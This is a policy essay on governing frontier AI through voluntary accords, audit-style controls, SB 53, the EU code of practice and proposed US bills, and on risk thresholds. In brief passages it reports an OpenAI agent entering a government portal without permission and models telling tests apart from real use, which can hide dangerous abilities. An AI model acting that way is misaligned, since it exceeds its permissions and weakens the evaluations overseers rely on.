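Supporters of this view also doubt that governments can keep up. Hassabis wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain was "probably only a few short years away". House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technical progress had helped make the proposals in an earlier House report on AI obsolete. A strategist at Tribeca Softtech preferred quick, imperfect standards to slow, perfect ones for matters such as evaluation methods, according to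 the Taiwanese news report *Google DeepMind執行長呼籲成立AI標準機構 加強監管前沿技術* (葉, 2026).

The history of auditing supports the argument about speed less than one might expect. COSO, a private body, took 21 years to revise its framework, while the PCAOB, a regulator, replaced AS2 in three. A single company can revise its own policy quickly, as Anthropic has done, but a shared text needs rivals to agree. AI companies have more reason to hurry than accountants did, but they would probably still revise a shared standard much more slowly than their own policies.

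The argument for a common minimum seems stronger. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20 percent to computing costs. Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each have a ten-month project limited by computing power. With monitoring, the project takes twelve months. If only Alder monitors its models, Birch finishes two months earlier, and Alder's managers will be tempted to switch the monitoring off. If both companies monitor their models, neither falls behind the other.

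The companies' leaders talk in similar terms. Nvidia's Jensen Huang said after the signing that developers were "moving together as one", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei said they all needed to work together to win the AI race safely. But even after an agreement, Birch could gain two months by quietly dropping the monitoring, so a common minimum is worth much more to Alder if somebody can check what Birch does.

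### Four layers borrowed from company accounts

The accord provides for such checks. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed it, and each company promised four layers of controls and audits. The table paraphrases the text published in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* and adds the closest equivalent in company accounts.

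| Layer | What each company promises | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor the models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep them from hacking other systems | Controls over financial reporting |
| Internal team | Make sure the controls operate as intended and that someone fixes any faults | Internal audit department |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls operate as intended | Outside audit firm |
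| Independent board committee | Oversee the work and receive reports from the staff and both sets of auditors | Audit committee of the board |

Anyone who has worked under section 404 would recognise these roles. But an audit firm also works from a framework, usually COSO's, that describes good control, and from AS 2201, which explains how to test for it. The accord has no equivalent of either document.

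Its wording also leaves a gap. The internal team and the external auditor must both establish whether controls are "operating as intended", which auditors call operating effectiveness, but neither clearly has to judge whether the controls were designed well enough. Birch's rule that researchers may keep encrypted copies of the weights on laptops could operate as intended and still let somebody carry one out of the building. A determined auditor could read the phrase more broadly, but Birch would have grounds to object.

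The accord lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats as examples of what to monitor, and its clause on hacking is an obvious response to that summer's incidents. Its passage on internal controls does not mention theft of model weights, which almost every published framework covers. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that some experts complained the language was vague, and that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form.

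Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the White House task force on AI, but that role is no evidence that he shaped the accord. Trump announced the task force on 4 October (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*), five days after the signing. The resemblance to company auditing invites speculation about Clayton because he chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, when it widened the exemption from outside audits of controls.

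### One text or six

On 3 December 2026, the task force and the companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review its compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

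These dates leave very little time. A committee that meets at the end of January may have to review compliance with standards that are only a few days old. Companies had nine months between the approval of AS2 and their first assessments, and many found that rushed. Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

"Minimum internal standards" could mean one text shared by all six companies or a separate text for each. "Minimum" suggests a floor under the whole industry, and the White House attributed the promise to "the signatories" as a group. But "internal" suggests that each company will write its own. The signatories also declared in the accord that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and each board committee reviews only its own company.

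The six companies seem much more likely to write separate private texts than a shared one. A shared text would require the rivals to agree on wording within about eight weeks, and SAFA, the obvious body to write it, may not exist by then. A company can also meet a private minimum easily, because it can set that minimum at whatever it already does.

The companies could still write six different texts under the same headings. Alder and Birch might each have a section on who may copy the weights, but with different rules. A reader could then at least see that Birch allows copies on laptops and Alder does not. The companies have promised to announce their roadmaps, which should give an early sign. If all six roadmaps use the same headings, somebody has probably coordinated them.

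The companies could build on work they have already done together. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry association called the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In 2025 the forum published a series of technical reports on putting frontier safety frameworks into practice, covering risk thresholds, tests of what models can do, safeguards, and third-party assessments.

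The reports are the closest thing the industry has to a joint draft. They give the companies a common account of the subject, but they describe practices without obliging any member to adopt them. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind still had no common standard, and their thresholds and names for safeguards differed.

### SAFA and the FINRA model

Hassabis wanted a stronger body than the forum. His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes FINRA as industry-funded and under government oversight. The new body would screen the most advanced models and could coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO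 Hassabis says nobody in the world knows what happens next* reported that the scheme would start as voluntary and later become mandatory.

In September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* then reported that the three were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027. They tentatively called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. The companies had wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026).

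| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Federal statute | Voluntary, later mandatory | None |
| Overseer | The SEC | The US government | No government body |
| Participants | Nearly every broker that deals with the public | Frontier developers, independent experts and open-source representatives | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as founders, with wider membership unsettled |
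| Powers | Can fine firms or expel them | Screens models and can coordinate a slowdown | Not set out |

FINRA gets its authority from the SEC and from a 1938 law that lets associations of brokers regulate their members under the SEC's supervision. FINRA has to submit its proposed rules to the SEC, which can reject them. A firm that FINRA expels can no longer sell securities to the public, though it can appeal to the SEC and then to the courts. If SAFA expelled a developer, the developer could still release its next model.

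Developers could ignore SAFA's standards too, much as companies could ignore COSO's framework in the 1990s.

SAFA's reported tasks are to set standards for testing models before release, to set standards for reporting safety incidents, and to certify outside auditors. None of these involves writing a control catalogue, but certifying auditors could lead to one. SAFA would almost certainly have to decide what auditors should know how to check, and those requirements might gradually turn into a list of expected controls.

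One executive whom 葉 cites thought the nuclear industry offered a better precedent than FINRA. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, US nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from some plants to review others. The operators had a strong motive to cooperate, because another accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them.

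AI companies may be in a similar position. In a September 2026 poll, 73 percent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). But the nuclear operators also had a federal regulator that could shut down their plants, so their record does not show that peer review works without such a regulator.

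### Promises without penalties

The White House announced no means of enforcing the accord, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes as "nonbinding". Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing. An analyst at the research firm Gartner objected more generally that a profit-making company has to put its shareholders first.

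Defenders reply that the accord is only a beginning. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said it was not "the only thing we will ever do", and the signatories wrote that it might make sense to turn the steps into law over time. The government has also kept some pressure on the companies. Its task force began work in October with a 120-day deadline, told them to report incidents, and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

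A voluntary standard can also gain legal force indirectly. US courts often treat an industry's normal practice as evidence of what reasonable care requires. OpenAI already faces a class action over the break-in at Hugging Face. In a similar future case, a lawyer could ask why the company had not used a control that the other five signatories all used. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also sue companies that mislead their customers, so it could sue over a false claim in a published roadmap.

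These routes to enforcement depend on the companies writing something specific and shared. A phrase like "robust internal controls" gives a court little to measure a company against, and six private texts would not establish a normal practice. A weak shared standard could even protect a careless company by letting it show that it had done everything its industry expected.

The record of purely voluntary promises, from COSO's early years to the White House commitments of 2023, is not encouraging. Even some people sympathetic to self-regulation want more than the accord offers. A former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can be effective, but safety and public trust also require the government and others to take part. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an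 Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the accord a positive step in many ways but said it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

### Whether incumbents would write rules to suit themselves

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but said the companies disagreed about who should write them, who should have a say, and "whose interests the rules are protecting". The Tribeca strategist who wanted quick standards similarly worried that the views of member companies would dominate the working groups of a body like FINRA.

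Gomez has an interest too. Cohere's policy scored lowest of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues assessed, so a demanding standard would probably cost it more than most. That doesn't make his complaint wrong, because a new AI developer would have the same trouble with fixed costs as small companies had under section 404. If Alder has $10 billion of revenue, a $20 million monitoring system would cost it 0.2 percent of that revenue. The same system would cost a newcomer with $50 million of revenue 40 percent.

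Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run their leading models on servers they control or rent, so they can filter what users ask. They might write a standard that requires every developer to do the same, without intending to shut anyone out. Developers of *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, could not comply however much they spent, because they can't see what people do with the downloaded copies.

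The companies could avoid much of this by writing control objectives and accepting different ways to meet them, as the PCAOB does for small companies. For example, an open-weight developer might remove dangerous material from its training data and have outsiders test whether users could restore the missing abilities. If the model failed those tests, the developer would still have to keep the weights private, which would be a reasonable burden for the standard to impose. Hassabis's proposal would also include independent experts and open-source representatives, but how many seats they had and whether they could block a rule would matter more than their presence.

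The history of accounting supports only part of Gomez's charge. COSO's sponsors all came from accounting and finance, but they consulted widely and published a draft that outsiders could criticize. The companies whose engineers know the systems best should probably write the first draft of an AI standard. If the same companies also approve the final text and decide who may audit it, Gomez's suspicion will be hard to answer.

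Competition law offers some protection against the worst abuses. US courts generally accept industry standards produced by a fair process, but companies that manipulate the process can be held liable. In 1980, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring packed a meeting of the private association that writes the US electrical code and voted down a plastic alternative. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that one of them was not immune from antitrust liability.

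The same law could also obstruct cooperation on safety. A court is unlikely to object to an agreement that no employee acting alone may copy weights. An agreement among rivals to delay their models is riskier, because it limits what customers can buy. FINRA has some protection from antitrust lawsuits because the SEC supervises its rules, but SAFA would not. The chairman of the FTC, one of the two federal agencies that enforce competition law, helps lead the White House task force. This may make a federal case over the accord less likely, but a state or an excluded rival could still sue.

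### Companies outside the agreement

The accord's six signatories do not include Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere or any Chinese developer. Six of the twelve companies whose policies METR compared have not signed. SAFA would begin with an even smaller group, since Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the accord but are not among the three companies planning SAFA.

Supporters can reasonably answer that a standard does not need every company at the start. Microsoft and Amazon sell access to some of the signatories' models, so those signatories could write controls into their contracts with the two companies. Business customers might also begin to expect a certificate from every supplier, which would put pressure on companies that had never signed. The executive who favoured the nuclear precedent argued that a trusted standard would give company boards something to cite in defence of their decisions.

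Foreign developers would be harder to bring in. An analyst whom 葉 cites thought other governments would distrust tests that the US government led in the name of national security, especially when the European Union, Britain and China already had their own arrangements. SAFA might avoid some of that distrust by operating without the US government, but it would lose the government's help in negotiating with other countries.

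The case for a common minimum depends on how many companies accept it. If a third laboratory stays out and skips the monitoring, it can finish the same project in ten months while Alder and Birch take twelve. Both would then be under pressure to abandon the agreement, and neither the accord nor SAFA, as reported, gives them a way to make the third laboratory join.

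## The case for writing the controls into law

A legislature could require the third laboratory to join. Schiff (2026), a Democratic senator from California, liked the idea of putting independent monitors inside AI companies but argued in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that requiring them at every company would take legislation. He added that Congress had already failed by letting social media companies regulate themselves.

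By December 2026 lawmakers had tried or proposed three designs. California makes companies write their own safety frameworks and follow them. The European Union has endorsed a common text that companies can use to show they obey its AI law. Members of the US Congress want the government to be able to block a dangerous model, and the administration has already held models back without a statute designed for the purpose. The argument for legal duties to report, give access and submit to tests is strong, but the argument for putting particular controls into a statute is weaker because legislators would struggle to keep those controls up to date.

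### Why a promise may not be enough

A company can drop a voluntary commitment as soon as it becomes expensive. When Anthropic adopted a looser framework in February 2026, nobody outside the company could have blocked it. Congress can also relax a legal duty, as it did when it exempted small companies from the audits under section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but it has to vote in public to do so.

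Only a government can compel a company to comply and punish it for refusing. An auditor under contract can ask Birch for the log of who opened its weights, but if Birch refuses, the auditor can only complain in its report or resign. A regulator with the right powers can fine Birch until it hands over the log. Representative Sara Jacobs, who is sponsoring one of the federal bills, said, "No industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

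The public also bears most of the harm. Suppose better security would cost Birch $50 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a theft of its weights from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. A theft would cost Birch $1 billion in lost business and everyone else $20 billion through the thieves' attacks. The security is then worth $15 million a year to Birch and $300 million to everyone else. Birch's managers could honestly conclude that it was a bad investment. Lawsuits might make Birch pay for some of the wider harm, but victims would have to trace an attack to the stolen model, and Birch can't pay out more than it owns.

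### Disclosure in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. It works like this:

1. The company writes and publishes a framework that covers, among other things, its capability thresholds, its safeguards and how it secures unreleased weights.
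2. It follows the framework, reviews it every year, and publishes any important change within 30 days, with its reasons.
3. When it releases a new frontier model, it publishes a summary of its risk assessments and of any part that outsiders played in them.
4. It reports critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and tells the authorities within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
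5. If it breaks these rules, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

SB 53 sets the topics that a company's framework must address and lets the company decide how to address them. If Birch's framework allows encrypted copies of the weights on laptops, Birch can keep them there without breaking the law. But if the framework also commits Birch to running software that blocks large transfers, and an engineer switches the software off for a month, Birch has broken the law. In auditing terms, SB 53 makes the operating effectiveness of controls a legal duty but leaves their design to the company.

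The law does not require an outside audit, so the state depends on incident reports, employees who speak up (the law protects them from retaliation), and readers who notice that a company has not kept its published commitments. In July 2026, for example, Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* reported that a release by SpaceXAI may have violated SB 53. For a company with $10 billion of revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.01 percent of a year's sales, so the publicity probably matters more than the fine.

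New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer and co-written by Ziosi, gives the fullest defence of this design. If governments act too early, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait for proof, serious harm may come first. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management, because they have most of the expertise, but makes them disclose enough for officials to verify their claims.

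The group knows the subject well but is not detached from it. One co-author has since joined the state office that receives the incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic. The "verify" half of the slogan is currently much less developed than the "trust" half, and the group admits that SB 53 should not be the final step and that California needs better ways to evaluate models and more information about serious incidents.

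### A text that the state endorses

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and provide an "adequate" level of security. The Act does not explain what counts as adequate, but a separate document, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, partly does.

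The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, including Ziosi and Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs the International AI Safety Report. Starting in autumn 2024, nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and campaign groups commented on drafts, and model developers also attended separate workshops with the experts. The experts published the final text on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline, and the Commission and member states endorsed it in early August. The process took roughly a quarter as long as COSO's framework did.

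Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they have to obey the Act either way. A company that signs can point to the code as evidence that it complies, while one that refuses has to prove compliance some other way. Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first to sign. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, complaining of legal uncertainty and measures that went beyond the Act. A year later Meta signed the White House accord, which carries no penalties.

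The safety and security chapter's ten commitments follow much the same procedure as the companies' own frameworks. A developer writes a framework, decides how much risk is acceptable, evaluates the model, and normally sends a report to the Commission's AI Office by the time the model goes on sale. The developer must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The AI Office sees the full documents, but the public may get only a summary or nothing. Compared with California, European officials can read more of what a company found, but the public can read less of what it promises.

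The chapter is unusually specific about security. The developer must state which attackers it intends to stop, including insiders. An appendix lists measures such as keeping a secure register of every stored copy of the weights, preventing unauthorised copying to devices the developer does not manage, and encrypting the weights. A developer may use a different measure if it achieves the same objective. The appendix is probably the nearest thing to a control catalogue for frontier AI that any government has endorsed, though it covers only security.

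Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to reduce a risk or take the model off the European market. It can also fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the company with $10 billion of revenue, the limit is $300 million, 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

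### Approval before release

The US government began holding back models in 2026 without passing a law to do so. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) describes an executive order of 2 June that set up voluntary security assessments and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. That month, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models because researchers had found ways around their safeguards. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), Anthropic had to withdraw both models on 12 June and could restore them on 1 July. By July, Transformer was reporting that OpenAI had "got clearance" to release GPT-5.6.

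LawAI, a legal research group, objected that officials had been caught by surprise and had improvised the controls on Fable, using powers of doubtful legality not designed for AI and giving the company no due process. It left open whether the controls were wise. Its objection is one of the better arguments for legislation, because a government frightened of a model will probably act with or without a suitable law, and a suitable law would at least give the company a hearing.

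Three federal bills would provide one. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them as they stood on 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how a model gets to market:

- **MONITOR**, which Schiff introduced on 3 December, is a true licensing scheme. Independent organisations would check each advanced model, and a developer could not release it without approval.
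- **SAFE AI**, from Jacobs, Republican Celeste Maloy and Democrat Don Beyer, would place government evaluators inside the companies. They would test models before the company used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.
- **FRONTIER**, from Democrat Lori Trahan, relies on independent organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards.

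SAFE AI is also the only one of the three that deals directly with the pace of progress. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre could make a company set and keep to limits on how fast its models' abilities grow. It could also require a given level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

The sponsors' descriptions mostly agree with this account but are milder. The November announcement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model. It mentions "an outside set of eyes" but not embedded government evaluators or limits on the growth of abilities. The sponsors were still asking for comments when they announced the outline. They published the draft text on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

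FRONTIER fits least well under the heading of approval. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains the July version, which Trahan has since revised. Large developers would publish a framework, as in California, and pay for a yearly audit of whether they followed it. Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards were good enough. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then suspend the model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding, or 90 days on a full one, and would have to justify the order at a hearing if the company asked for one. Under this version a model could go on sale without prior approval, which MONITOR would require.

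### What happens to the laptops

The same duty would work differently under each of these designs, as Birch's laptop policy illustrates. The table shows what each design would mean for the security of Birch's weights.

| Design | What Birch must do | Who checks | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish its security practices and follow them | The state attorney general, without a required audit | Up to $1 million per violation |
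| EU Act and code | Name the attackers it means to stop, register every copy, and prevent copying to unmanaged devices, or achieve the same by other means | The Commission's AI Office | Up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million |
| FRONTIER, July version | Publish security practices that meet federal minimum requirements, and follow them | A yearly auditor, plus a licensed verifier for the largest developers | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
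| Approval before release | Satisfy any security standard that the regulator makes a condition of approval | Government evaluators or licensed organisations | No release |

California would let Birch keep the laptops if it said so in public. Under the European code, Birch could keep them only if it managed and registered each one, or found an equally effective protection. Under FRONTIER, the outcome would depend on minimum requirements that the regulator had not yet written.

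Approval before release is poorly suited to protecting model weights from theft. A thief can copy the weights as soon as training has produced something worth stealing, which may be months before the company applies for permission to sell the model. SAFE AI partly avoids this problem because its tests also come before internal use. Release approval makes more sense for safeguards against misuse by customers, who can't misuse a model until they have access to it.

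The designs also differ on what counts as an incident. Under SB 53, a theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. FRONTIER's July version has no such condition, so Birch would have to report the theft even if nobody had used the stolen copy yet. The federal definition is better for weights because nobody can recall a stolen copy.

### Fixing immature methods in law

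Legislators could easily choose a method that later stops working. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. If a statute had named the best test of 2024, companies might still have to run it in 2026, and regulators might still have to accept a passing result.

Thresholds based on computing power have a similar weakness, because gains in ability increasingly come from work done after a model's initial training. FRONTIER's July version counts later modifications towards its 10²⁶ threshold, which helps. But according to the sponsor's summary, the regulator could only raise the thresholds. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

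The usual remedy is to put the duty in the statute and the details in a text that is easier to change, as Congress did with section 404. Australia plans something similar. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a government portal for health-insurance statistics without permission, and on 10 November the prime minister announced six duties for frontier developers, according to *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026). Developers would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, submit models to independent evaluation, report significant incidents quickly, publish their frameworks, and update their practices as standards evolve. Because of the last duty, Parliament would not have to name the standards in the statute, but someone would still have to write them. The government had not yet settled the penalties or which companies the rules would cover.

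The dilemma over evidence is also less severe for some duties than for others. An unnecessary rule about reporting incidents would create some extra paperwork, but a rule requiring the wrong safeguard could lead companies to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on it and neglect a better one. Governments can therefore reasonably act early on reporting and access, even if they are right to wait on detailed controls. Bengio and colleagues describe the same dilemma as the Carnegie group in nearly the same words, but their agreement adds little support because several people worked on both reports.

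### Long waits and overlapping rules

Hashim and colleagues think SAFE AI's biggest problem is how long it would take to apply. Its emergency powers would apply almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. If Congress passed it in June 2027, companies would not face most of its duties until December 2028.

Congress may not move even that fast. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors of any of the three that have not passed will have to start again in January 2027. Still, some delay is useful, since the rush before the first audits under AS2 probably added to their cost. A law that starts with reporting duties and emergency powers, and adds tests of controls later, would waste less of that time.

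Companies also complain about having to satisfy several governments at once. If Birch discovers a reportable incident, California gives it 15 days to report and New York gives it 72 hours, while the European code sets deadlines of between two and 15 days depending on the harm. Birch can meet all of these by working to the shortest deadline and filling in several forms. The extra paperwork is irritating, but it costs very little compared with a frontier training run.

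A conflict over substance would be more serious, for example if one government required a company to keep detailed logs of users' requests and another required it to delete them. Federal lawmakers could prevent such conflicts between states by overriding state laws, and for much of 2026 they planned to. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a June draft that would have restricted state rules for three years. The July version of FRONTIER would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that a Senate draft would also override state laws. By December, none of the three leading bills would have overridden stronger state laws.

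This makes a single American catalogue less likely in the short run. It also protects the states' rules from a weak federal replacement, which companies have tried to write. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called the draft much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent. Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Companies can influence a law as well as a private standard, but in this case outsiders saw the text in time to object.

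### Whether the law makes frameworks vaguer

A law that punishes companies only for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose Birch's security team wants its framework to say that two people approve every export of weights, but its lawyers prefer "appropriate access controls". Under SB 53, one missing signature could put Birch in breach of the security team's wording, but the state would find it very hard to prove a breach of the lawyers' wording.

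WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, already advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress and regulators. The advice is sensible, and some companies will probably follow it by removing numbers from their commitments.

It is hard to say how much of the vagueness comes from the law. Companies were already using phrases like "may consider" before SB 53 took effect, and OpenAI published its 35-second limit on stopping a model almost a year later. Customers, employees and investors may reward a specific promise enough to outweigh the legal risk. But a company that expects to miss a target has little reason to publish it.

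Regulators can reduce the problem by setting a minimum level of detail. The Carnegie group lists how much detail frameworks must include among California's most important early choices, and FRONTIER's July version would give the federal regulator 180 days to write minimum requirements. The requirements for securing model weights could be concrete, such as a register of every copy. A minimum for a model's dangerous abilities would be much harder to write, because the companies don't yet measure them in the same way.

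## The case for agreeing on measurements before controls

A regulator could order Birch to register every copy of its weights without knowing anything about what its models can do. Orders that would cost Birch more, such as monitoring every request or holding a model back, require the regulator to decide which models are dangerous enough to need them and how well the monitoring has to work. Some researchers therefore think a list of controls is premature until the companies share a measure of risk.

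Anthropic partly conceded the point in the July 2026 version of its policy. It said it could not yet specify in advance which tests would determine whether a model had crossed a threshold, or which safeguards would be enough, and that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment might differ greatly from another's.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed attempt at a shared measure. It proposes a common floor and a common procedure for measuring whether a model has reached it, though companies could still set stricter limits for themselves. The method gives a usable but uncertain floor for cyberattacks and none yet for biology. For automated AI research, the paper proposes a test based on the speed of progress.

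### Limits on risk in other industries

Some regulators already set numerical limits on risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from aviation and nuclear power. In the United States, a failure that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In Britain, a nuclear plant's annual risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

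These are *risk thresholds*, which limit how likely and how severe a harm may be. With such a limit, the regulator can answer both of its questions about Birch. Birch needs more protection if its estimated risk is above the limit, and it has enough once the estimate falls below. The limit also leaves the choice of controls open, so nobody has to commit to safety measures that may soon be out of date.

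Even so, Koessler and colleagues thought risk estimates were too unreliable for companies to base decisions on them alone. They recommended that a company first choose how much risk is acceptable, then work out which model abilities would push risk above that level, and base its decisions mainly on those abilities. They also warned that a risk limit gives a company a reason to produce low estimates.

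*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) usefully adds that a threshold should lead different evaluators with the same resources to the same verdict on a model. The companies' current wording would often fail this test, as Birch's hacking model showed.

SaferAI, the group that scored the companies' frameworks, supplied much of the rest of the method. The proposal behind those scores, as Stelling and colleagues explain, pairs a measure of risk with a measure of how well the safeguards work. For example, if a model scores above a set mark on a hacking test, its filters might have to stop 99 percent of harmful requests. Murray and others at SaferAI then set out six steps for estimating risk:

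1. Describe a scenario.
2. Model how it leads to harm.
3. Estimate the harm without AI.
4. Choose a test that tracks the relevant ability.
5. Estimate how much AI adds.
6. Combine the results.

### Calculating the added harm

Anterola and colleagues apply these steps to each *pathway*, meaning a kind of attack by a kind of attacker. The expected harm from a pathway in a year is:

**expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success**

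The added harm is the expected harm with the AI model minus the expected harm without it, summed over all the pathways.

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a year to hold companies' data to ransom. They succeed 2 percent of the time, and each success costs the victim $5 million, so the expected harm is $100 million a year. Birch then releases a model that helps with such attacks. Criminals now make 1,200 attempts a year and succeed 3 percent of the time, so the expected harm rises by $80 million, to $180 million a year.

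The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Without the model | With the model | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 million | $180 million | $80 million |
| Success with the model is 3.5%, not 3% | $100 million | $210 million | $110 million |
| Success without the model is 2.5%, not 2% | $125 million | $180 million | $55 million |
| Criminals make 2,000 attempts with the model, not 1,200 | $100 million | $300 million | $200 million |
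| Each success costs $2 million, not $5 million | $40 million | $72 million | $32 million |
| Only the 200 extra attempts benefit from the model | $100 million | $130 million | $30 million |

If the limit were $100 million, a difference of half a percentage point in one success rate would determine whether Birch's model was acceptable, and nobody knows these rates that precisely.

Anterola and colleagues make the same assumption as the last row in their cyber estimates. They count the extra attacks a model makes possible, but not the extra success of criminals who would have attacked anyway. Their general formula includes both and would give $80 million here. The assumption probably makes their estimates too low, since existing criminals can use a new model as easily as newcomers can.

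The final step adjusts for how the company releases the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply the added harm by an exposure number, which is 1 if anyone can use the model through the company's servers. It is 2 if the company publishes the weights, because users can then strip out the safeguards. For attacks on company networks, the number is 0.55 if filters screen requests and 0.009 if only vetted customers get access. Birch's $80 million would become $160 million with open weights, $44 million with filters and about $700,000 with vetting.

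The choice of release therefore changes the answer more than 200-fold, far more than any row in the table does. The exposure numbers are also guesses, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. No published measurements of how often criminals get past a company's vetting or filters are good enough to replace them.

### A floor for cyberattacks

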